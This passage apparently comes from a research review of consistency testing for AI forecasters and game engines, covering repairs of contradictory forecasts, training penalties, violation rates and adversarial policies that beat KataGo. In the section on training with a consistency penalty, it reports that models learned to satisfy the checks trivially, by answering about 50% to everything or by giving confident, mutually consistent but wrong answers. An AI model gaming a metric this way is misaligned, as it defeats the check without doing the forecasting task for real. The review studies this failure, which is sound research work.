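The program's own answers can still contradict each other, because it writes new related questions for each question it is asked. Suppose it uses the paraphrase rule, and the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The program would answer the original question with about 55%, a compromise between 50% and 60%, and the first paraphrase with about 65%, a compromise between 60% and 70%. The two answers would still be about 10 percentage points apart, as they were before.

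To reduce the remaining contradictions, Paleka and colleagues applied the program to its own output up to four times. For a rule with two questions, each round doubles the number of forecasts, so four rounds need 16 forecasts to answer one question. Because of the cost, they used only GPT-4o-mini and three rules: negation, paraphrase and expected evidence.

The forecasts became more consistent on whichever rule the program used, and additional rounds improved consistency further. Consistency improved most on negation and least on expected evidence. When the program used negation and paraphrase in turn, consistency improved on both, and correcting for one didn't make the other worse. But the forecasts didn't reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

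### Why the guaranteed improvement can disappear

The lack of improvement in accuracy doesn't contradict the theorem. For the earlier example with forecasts of 50% and 60%, the table shows the logarithmic penalty for each forecast if the event happens, where lower is better.

| Question | Before the repair | After the repair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen? | 0.693 | 0.800 | +0.106 |
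| Will it not happen? | 0.916 | 0.800 | −0.117 |
| Total | 1.609 | 1.599 | −0.010 |

The total improves by 0.01, as the theorem guarantees. But the user asked only whether the event would happen, and that forecast gets worse, falling from 50% to 45%. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast the user asked for improves and the one for the opposite question gets worse.

On average, the repair's effect on the forecast for the user's question depends on which of the two original forecasts was better. If they were equally good, the repair improves both. If the model is worse at forecasting the artificial opposite question, the repair mixes a worse forecast into a better one.

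For the Brier score, we can calculate when this happens. Let *B* be the model's score on the original questions, *B*′ its score on the opposite questions, and *d* the amount by which each pair misses 100%. If the repair moves both forecasts by an equal amount, the new score on either set of questions is

(*B* + *B*′)/2 − (average of *d*²)/4.

The same formula applies to averaging a network's evaluations of two rotated boards. Averaging improves the forecasts on the original questions only if *B*′ is worse than *B* by less than half the average of *d*².

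*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, but the second chance can't be higher than the first. The smallest repair is to change both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the repair makes the first forecast worse, since it was already correct, but the total squared error still falls because the second forecast's squared error falls by more than the first's rises.

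Their data show how this works in practice. They asked GPT-5.1, with access to web search, about 1,587 questions from ForecastBench and about related questions that another model wrote. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their opposites, and the average squared contradiction was 0.047. By the formula above, repairing only these pairs would give a score of about 0.152 on both sets. The opposites would improve by 14%, and the original questions would not improve at all. (This is a calculation from their averages and not a result they report.)

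### Using the forecaster's reasons

A simple repair adjusts the probabilities without accounting for which forecast has better evidence. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a model to also read the reasons given for each forecast. For each ForecastBench question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the opposite question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately and gave its reasons. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts and reasons in the group, about seven on average, and produced a new probability for each question.

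They trained the smaller model to minimize three quantities with nearly equal weight: the Brier score on resolved questions, a penalty for contradictions, and the distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts, included to discourage needless changes. To prevent leakage, they tested the smaller model only on questions published after its release and restricted GPT-5.1's searches to earlier sources.

The new forecasts had a Brier score of 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%, and the different measures of contradiction fell by 82% to 90%. This may look like evidence that consistency makes forecasts more accurate. But Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time and tried simpler alternatives:

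| Method | Brier score | Sums that miss 100% | Events in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No reasons from GPT-5.1 | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest repair that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
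| GPT-5.1 told to make its own forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The model was about as accurate without the penalty for contradictions, and the small difference is well within chance. Replacing the related questions with repeated runs of the same question also barely changed accuracy. But removing the reasons eliminated most of the improvement in accuracy, even though the forecasts stayed nearly as consistent.

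When GPT-5.1 received the related questions together with the rules the answers had to satisfy, it removed every contradiction, but its Brier score got 4% worse. The smallest repair also removed every contradiction and improved the score by 2.8%. Both sets of consistent forecasts were based on the same original answers, but their Brier scores differed by almost 7% of the original score.

Yuan and colleagues say the penalty, the related questions and the reasons are all necessary for improving both consistency and accuracy. That is fair if the aim is to improve both, but only the reasons made a clear difference to accuracy. The best argument for the penalty is that it removes many more contradictions without measurably reducing accuracy. Someone who uses several related forecasts in one decision may want fewer contradictions even if no single forecast improves.

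Making the forecasts more accurate made them more consistent. Averaging ten forecasts reduces random errors, and it removed about half of the contradictions even though it doesn't involve comparing related questions. Training without the penalty had a similar effect. We would expect this if the same errors cause both inaccuracy and contradictions. Reducing those errors would then reduce both, but reconciling the contradictory numbers would leave most of the errors in place.

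But training for accuracy doesn't always improve consistency this much. The forecasting training in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reduced the arbitrage profit against Qwen3-8B by 15%, but reduced the model's contradictions on the frequentist metric by only 4%.

### Penalizing contradictions during training

Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to correct the forecasts. Andrews instead proposes penalizing the forecaster itself, with the penalty equal to the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against it. Calculating this penalty requires only the model's answers, so training wouldn't have to wait for events to resolve. He suggests that a second model could search for questions on which the first is likely to give contradictory answers, and that these should include different wordings of the same problem. He reports no experiments of his own and stresses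 that a model's forecasts can be perfectly coherent and still be badly wrong.

Andrews and Sarkar add that the penalty scores a whole set of related forecasts at once and is exact, whereas many training methods rely on another model's estimate of how good an answer is. They hope it would teach models to consider related events even when a user asks about only one.

Dragonevskiy tried a version of this on true-or-false factual questions with known answers. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small language model, to answer them. Some runs added a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make when the model contradicted itself on a statement and its negation or answered differently in two question formats. The table shows the typical profit on negations, the share of facts the model got right, and the share of short chains of reasoning it completed correctly.

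| Training | Profit on negations | Facts | Reasoning chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| Facts only | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and penalty | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |

The penalty almost eliminated the contradictions but made the model less accurate, on average, than training on facts alone. Two of the four runs with the penalty failed, and at least one of the others did about as well as the runs without it. Dragonevskiy found two kinds of failure, both easy ways to avoid the penalty. A model could give every statement a probability of about 50%, or it could give extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth.

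Accuracy can also rise while consistency falls. When the model was trained on facts alone, the share of facts it got right rose from 55% to 86%, but its contradictions on negation increased too. In a later set of ten runs they rose less, to 0.282, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but they did not shrink along with the errors.

In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy weakened the penalty and added a Brier score on the related statements whose truth was known. The score penalizes answering 50% to everything and being confidently wrong. Over ten runs, the profit on negations averaged 0.0015 and the model got 85% of the facts right, compared with 83% when trained on facts alone. Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it.

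Training on the Brier score without the penalty still reduced the profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118, because a model that learns that a statement is true and its negation is false also learns to give them probabilities that sum to one. The penalty accounted for the rest of the reduction and all of the improvement across question formats.

The same settings were less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters. The contradictions on negation disappeared, but in one of the four runs accuracy on facts fell to 51%, which is no better than guessing. Dragonevskiy thinks the settings need adjusting for each size of model.

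He also compared training with repairing the untrained model's answers. The repair raised the share of correct answers from 53% to 61% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but lowered it from 50% to 47% on pairs of paraphrases. This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the Brier score. For example, if the model assigns probabilities of 55% and 35% to two paraphrases, the repair changes both to 45%. If the statement is true, one correct answer becomes wrong, even though the total Brier score improves.

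Training a model on forecasts is harder than training it on facts, because the correct answers aren't known until later. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained only for consistency could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better, and suggest using an adversary that picks the checks the model is likely to fail. That would make the checks harder to satisfy with a trick, but it wouldn't identify which consistent forecasts are right. Yuan and colleagues addressed this by including resolved questions in the training.

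## What does a violation rate say about whether a system is coherent?

A violation rate depends as much on the test as on the system, so if a system breaks a consistency rule in 5% of tests, we can't conclude that it is 5% incoherent. We can still learn something from the rate, but we first need to know what the answers are for and who chooses the questions.

### The rate depends on the test

Fluri and colleagues' 2023 test of a legal classifier shows how much the violation rate depends on the choice of inputs. When they reworded a random fact in each of 500 human-rights cases, the classifier seldom changed its verdict. They then applied the same kind of rewording to the fact that carried the most weight in the classifier's last attention layer, which determines how much each fact counts. In that experiment, 50% of the "no breach" verdicts flipped to "breach", and 7% of the "breach" verdicts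 flipped the other way.

The rate also depends on what is counted. The 5% violation rate in the bail test is a share of suspects. GPT-3.5-turbo was given ten altered records per suspect, so as few as 0.5% of the altered records may have produced a contradiction. A contradiction here means that the model refused bail on the real record but granted it on an altered one, so a suspect granted bail on the real record can't produce one. Among the suspects the model refused, the rate is therefore presumably above 5%.

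Changing the threshold can reverse a comparison. Of the two versions of Stockfish that were about equally strong, the one with the network had forced-move gaps above 0.05 in 11.1% of positions, compared with 15.6% for the one with the formula. But it had gaps above 0.5 in 0.8% of positions, compared with 0.4% for the other. Which version counts as more coherent depends on whether one considers many small contradictions worse than a few large ones.

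The best reply is that every test score depends on the questions, and we still learn something when two students sit the same exam. Violation rates are likewise useful for comparing systems on the same inputs, as long as the tester reports several thresholds. If the inputs come from ordinary use, the rate also estimates how often a user will get contradictory answers.

When someone is searching for contradictions, the effort needed to find one is more informative than the violation rate on random samples. A genetic algorithm found up to ten times as many large gaps in Leela's evaluations as random sampling did, so the rate from random sampling can underestimate how often a deliberate search will succeed.

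### Systems that pass because they know little

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question exactly satisfies seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues use: negation, paraphrase, consequence, "and", "or", and-or, and expected evidence. It breaks the other three every time. The conditional rule, for example, requires the forecast for "P and Q" to equal 50% × 50%, or 25%, but the forecaster gives 50%.

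If each rule has the same number of question sets, the constant forecaster's violation rate is 30%. The average for o1-mini over the ten rules was 46% on questions from forecasting sites and 48% on questions from news articles. The order is the same on the arbitrage metric, where the average guaranteed profit is 0.042 against the constant forecaster and 0.06 against o1-mini. (The figures for the constant forecaster are calculated from the rules, not taken from published results.) By both measures, a forecaster that gives every question the same probability is more consistent than o1-mini, which forecasts better than chance.

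Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster would struggle to pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent model of the world, and they suggest sampling checks at random so that training can cover many of them with little compute. Variety helps, provided the tester looks at each rule separately. The constant forecaster violates three rules 100% of the time, but its average violation rate hides this.

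No set of consistency checks can exclude every useless forecaster. For example, a forecaster could be certain that nothing important will change, and give 100% to every statement that would be true if things stayed as they are and 0% to every other statement. These forecasts are coherent because they come from a single probability distribution, which puts all its weight on one outcome, so even an adversarial search for the hardest checks won't find a violation. The forecaster has to be good at logic to work out which statements fit its scenario, but it doesn't have to know anything about the future.

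Dragonevskiy trained a model with 7 billion parameters to avoid contradictions. Its measured incoherence fell almost to zero, but its confidence also rose almost to the maximum on most questions. He concludes that part of the apparent coherence was "confident degeneration".

If a chess evaluator only counts pieces, rotating the board, reflecting it or swapping the sides doesn't change the count. The evaluator would therefore beat Leela on the board-transformation and side-swap checks, although it would play terribly. It would fail the recommended-move check whenever the recommended move captures something, because the capture changes the count.

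Trivial consistency is not a serious worry for chess engines, because anyone can measure an engine's strength separately by counting its wins. Forecasters need a similar second measurement, such as a Brier score on resolved questions. Without one, a low violation rate doesn't show whether a forecaster has good judgment.

### Does a contradictory evaluation lead to a contradictory choice?

A chess player only needs to know which move is best. Suppose an engine rates two moves at 0.3 and 0.1, then rates the same moves at 0.8 and 0.6 after the tester rotates the board. The two ratings of each move should be equal but differ by 0.5, yet the engine picks the same move both times. More generally, if every evaluation is wrong by at most *e*, the engine still picks the better of two moves whenever their true values differ by more than 2*e*.

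For choices, coherence means acting as if to maximize the expected value of some utility function, which gives every outcome a number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences between gambles have this form exactly when they meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other 50% leads to the same result in both cases. The same holds for any other percentage above zero.
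- Continuity: no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.

Paleka and colleagues propose testing decision-making AI systems for intransitive preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what it started with.

The chess checks don't test these conditions directly. An engine that gives each move a number and plays the move with the highest one can't have intransitive preferences among the moves in a position, however bad the numbers are. A choice that looks like a mistake may also be coherent under a different utility function. Suppose one move guarantees a draw, and another wins 40% of the time and loses 60%. On Leela's scale these are worth 0 and −0.2, so Leela takes the draw. A player who needs to win this game to win the tournament should choose the second move. Both choices are coherent, because the two players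 value a draw differently.

A tester can avoid this problem by changing only details that can't matter under any sensible utility function. If an engine plays a winning move on one board and a losing move on its mirror image, no reasonable way of valuing wins and draws explains both choices. The bail test also works on choices, since the model outputs a decision.

The recommended-move check comes close to testing choices. Leela recommended Re8, then gave Black no chance of winning after that move. If Black had any move that didn't lose, Leela's second evaluation conflicts with its recommendation.

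In Lan and colleagues' Go tests with up to two meaningless stones, bad choices were no harder to provoke than bad evaluations.

Forecasts don't rank a fixed list of moves, so whether a contradiction between them changes a choice depends on the decision they are used for. Gemini's two forecasts for a Chinese blockade or quarantine of Taiwan, for example, were 35% and 12%. Suppose a shipping company can spend $1 million on a precaution that would save it $4 million if either happened. The precaution is worth buying if the probability is above 25%, so the company would buy it at 35% but not at 12%. If the precaution cost $2 million, the probability would have to be above 50%, and the company would decline with either forecast.

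The two forecasts therefore lead to different choices exactly when the ratio of cost to savings is between 12% and 35%. If these ratios were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a contradiction of 23 percentage points would change 23% of decisions. So the size of a contradiction has a practical meaning for forecasts that it doesn't have for chess evaluations.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

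When people act on a forecast, even a clear contradiction may not prove an error. Suppose a trusted model publishes the probability that a bank will suffer a run. If it publishes 5%, customers stay calm and the true chance is 5%, but if it publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance is 90%. Each forecast is a fixed point, meaning it is correct once people have reacted to it.

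Now a tester asks one copy of the model for the probability of a run and another copy for the probability of no run. The first answers 5% and the second answers 10%. The answers add up to 15%, far below the 100% the negation rule requires, yet either would have been correct if the model had published it.

Fluri and colleagues point out that the test itself can have this effect. If people refuse to follow a model's recommendation because it fails a consistency check, the model's forecast of what would happen needed to account for the check.

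### Beating superhuman Go programs

Some contradictions matter because another party can exploit them. A Dutch book proves this is possible for a set of probabilities, and an opponent that wins proves it for a game-playing program. The standard measure is exploitability, how much more the best possible opponent can score against a program than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for Go, but any opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound on it.

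Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversarial opponents against KataGo. Go programs normally learn by playing themselves, but these learned by playing a fixed copy of KataGo, using its network to predict its replies. The researchers could query that network but not look inside it.

The researchers trained their first opponent with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers then blocked this trick and trained another opponent with about 14% of KataGo's training compute.

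The second opponent exploits a real weakness in KataGo's judgment. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's search is measured in visits, which are comparable to nodes. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this opponent. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

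This opponent loses to amateurs, while KataGo beats professionals. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others by training new attackers against each:

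| Defense | Wins for the new attacker | KataGo-style program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions (network from May 2024) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker, then a defender | 42% | 65,536 |
| A transformer network instead of a convolutional one | 78% | 65,536 |

All three attackers in the table use some form of the ring. Their rings differ in ways that are subtle to a human, who can defend against all of them equally easily. But a defense learned against one kind of ring didn't carry over well to the next.

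The defenses made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, an earlier attacker won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, but only 27% at 65,536. After the nine rounds, one new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

Convolutional networks process the board through small local patches, which could make it hard to recognize a large ring. Transformers can relate distant points directly, but one that Tseng and colleagues trained to roughly the level of top human players still lost to a ring attack. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions. Combining the two designs may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in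 Board Games* (2024) reports that doing so made the ring attack significantly less successful.

The newest KataGo network in these tests is from May 2024, so they don't show whether current versions are still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think a fully robust program may be possible, because defending against any one known attack takes little computing power. The difficulty is finding enough different attacks to train on. In their nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders.

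### Would a consistency check have found the ring?

KataGo's error differs from most of the contradictions in the chess tests. In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before it lost the ring.

As long as the estimate stays at 99%, KataGo's evaluations before and after each move agree, so the recommended-move check finds no violation. A rotation check wouldn't help much either, because rotating the board leaves the ring intact. The recommended-move check could detect the error only around the moment when the estimate collapses, and a tester who sampled ordinary games would rarely reach that moment because rings seldom arise in them.

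Conversely, a system can contradict itself in a way that nobody can easily exploit. Stockfish gave conflicting evaluations of the position from Carlsen's game and its mirror image, but an opponent can't mirror the board mid-game. Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to the experiments with meaningless stones. The altered input implies that KataGo chose a poor move on its previous turn. An attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

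A violation rate and a loss rate against a hostile opponent measure different things, and neither predicts the other. But the failures they measure do overlap, since any opponent who sees the checkmate after Re8 can exploit Leela's error. In both Re8 and the ring, the network misjudges the position, and the search doesn't correct the mistake in time.

Contradictory forecasts are easier to exploit than contradictory chess evaluations, because someone betting against a forecaster can choose the questions and their wording, while a chess opponent can only make legal moves.

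### What standard suits a reasoner with limited time?

Full coherence is too strict a standard for any real system. Mathematics determines whether the billionth decimal digit of π is a 7, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must give that claim a probability of 0 or 1. Someone who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly say 10%. A chess evaluation of 0.3 is the same kind of estimate.

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard in *Logical Induction* (2016). In their setup, an imagined reasoner publishes probabilities every day, forever, and traders bet against those probabilities. Each trader's strategy must be computable in polynomial time, so a trader can't solve every problem that is hard for the reasoner. The reasoner meets the standard if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

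This permits contradictions, such as giving an event 50% and its negation 60% today. A trader may make money from them, as long as the trader's total profit doesn't keep growing without limit. The reasoner may also assign 10% to the digit of π until it has had time to work the digit out.

No violation rate can show that a system fails this standard, because any finite number of contradictions gives each trader a finite profit. But the standard suggests which contradictions are worst. If a model's forecasts for events and their negations often fail to add up to 100%, a trader can find the errors by simple addition, and could profit forever if the model never improved. Contradictions that take an enormous search to find are less serious.

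Dragonevskiy instead limits how many statements the trader may combine in one bet. For any fixed limit, a computer can check all the allowed bets in polynomial time. A forecaster can then be coherent on bets that combine up to a certain number of statements and incoherent on bets that combine more.

He predicted that a model trained against bets of one size would become coherent on new bets of that size but not on larger ones. His own experiment seems to count against this, since the improvement carried over to a larger pattern in every run. But in half of those runs the model had collapsed into giving uninformative answers, which are easy to keep consistent.

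De Bona and the philosopher Julia Staffel have argued that even when perfect coherence is out of reach, getting closer to it brings greater benefits. The Brier score shows how this can work. Suppose forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation are moved halfway toward the nearest consistent pair, to 47.5% and 57.5%. The table shows the sum of the two squared errors.

| Forecasts | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
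|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.6100 | 0.4100 |
| 47.5% and 57.5% | 0.60625 | 0.40625 |
| 45% and 55% | 0.6050 | 0.4050 |

Halving the contradiction halves the profit a trader can guarantee per unit staked, from 0.05 to 0.025, and brings three quarters of the improvement in the score that removing it entirely would bring. The first steps toward coherence therefore improve the score the most. This holds only for movement toward the nearest consistent pair.

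Approximate coherence also protects long chains of reasoning. Suppose each step in an argument draws a conclusion from the previous one and one extra premise. Perfect coherence requires the doubt about a conclusion to be no larger than the doubts about its premises added together. Dragonevskiy shows that if a system exceeds this limit by at most δ at each step, and has a doubt of at most ε about each extra premise, its doubt about the final conclusion after *n* steps is at most

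(its doubt about the starting point) + *n*(ε + δ).

When a perfectly coherent system reasons through ten steps, with 1% doubt about the starting point and about each extra premise, its doubt about the conclusion is at most 11%. If a system breaks the rule by up to one percentage point per step, the violations add at most ten points, which raises the limit to 21%. After a hundred steps, the limit is above 100% for both systems, so the formula gives no useful guarantee.

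### Incoherence as variation between runs

A 2026 paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, defines "incoherence" differently. It compares a model's answers over repeated runs of the same task and divides the errors into bias, which is the same in every run, and variance, which changes from run to run. A model is incoherent in this sense if variance makes up a large share of its error.

The two meanings can come apart completely. Suppose the right probability for both an event and its negation is 50%, and compare three forecasters:

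| Answers for the event and its negation | Share of error due to variance | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Always 70% and 30% | 0% | None |
| Always 70% and 70% | 0% | 40 points every time |
| Each answer is 30% or 70% at random | 100% | 40 points half the time |

A formula explains the pattern. Let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the biases of the two forecasts and *v*₁ and *v*₂ their variances. If the random errors are independent, the average squared contradiction is

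(*b*₁ + *b*₂)² + *v*₁ + *v*₂.

A negation check therefore detects all of the variance but only the bias that doesn't cancel out. The first forecaster is wrong by 20 points on each question but passes because its errors have opposite signs.

Language models' contradictions seem to come more from bias than from variance. Random variation explained only a small part of them in the 2023 paraphrase test and in GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts, so measuring only the variation between runs would miss most of them.

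A tester can find the variance by asking the same question many times, but has to know the right answer to calculate the variance's share of the error. Consistency checks don't require knowing the right answer.
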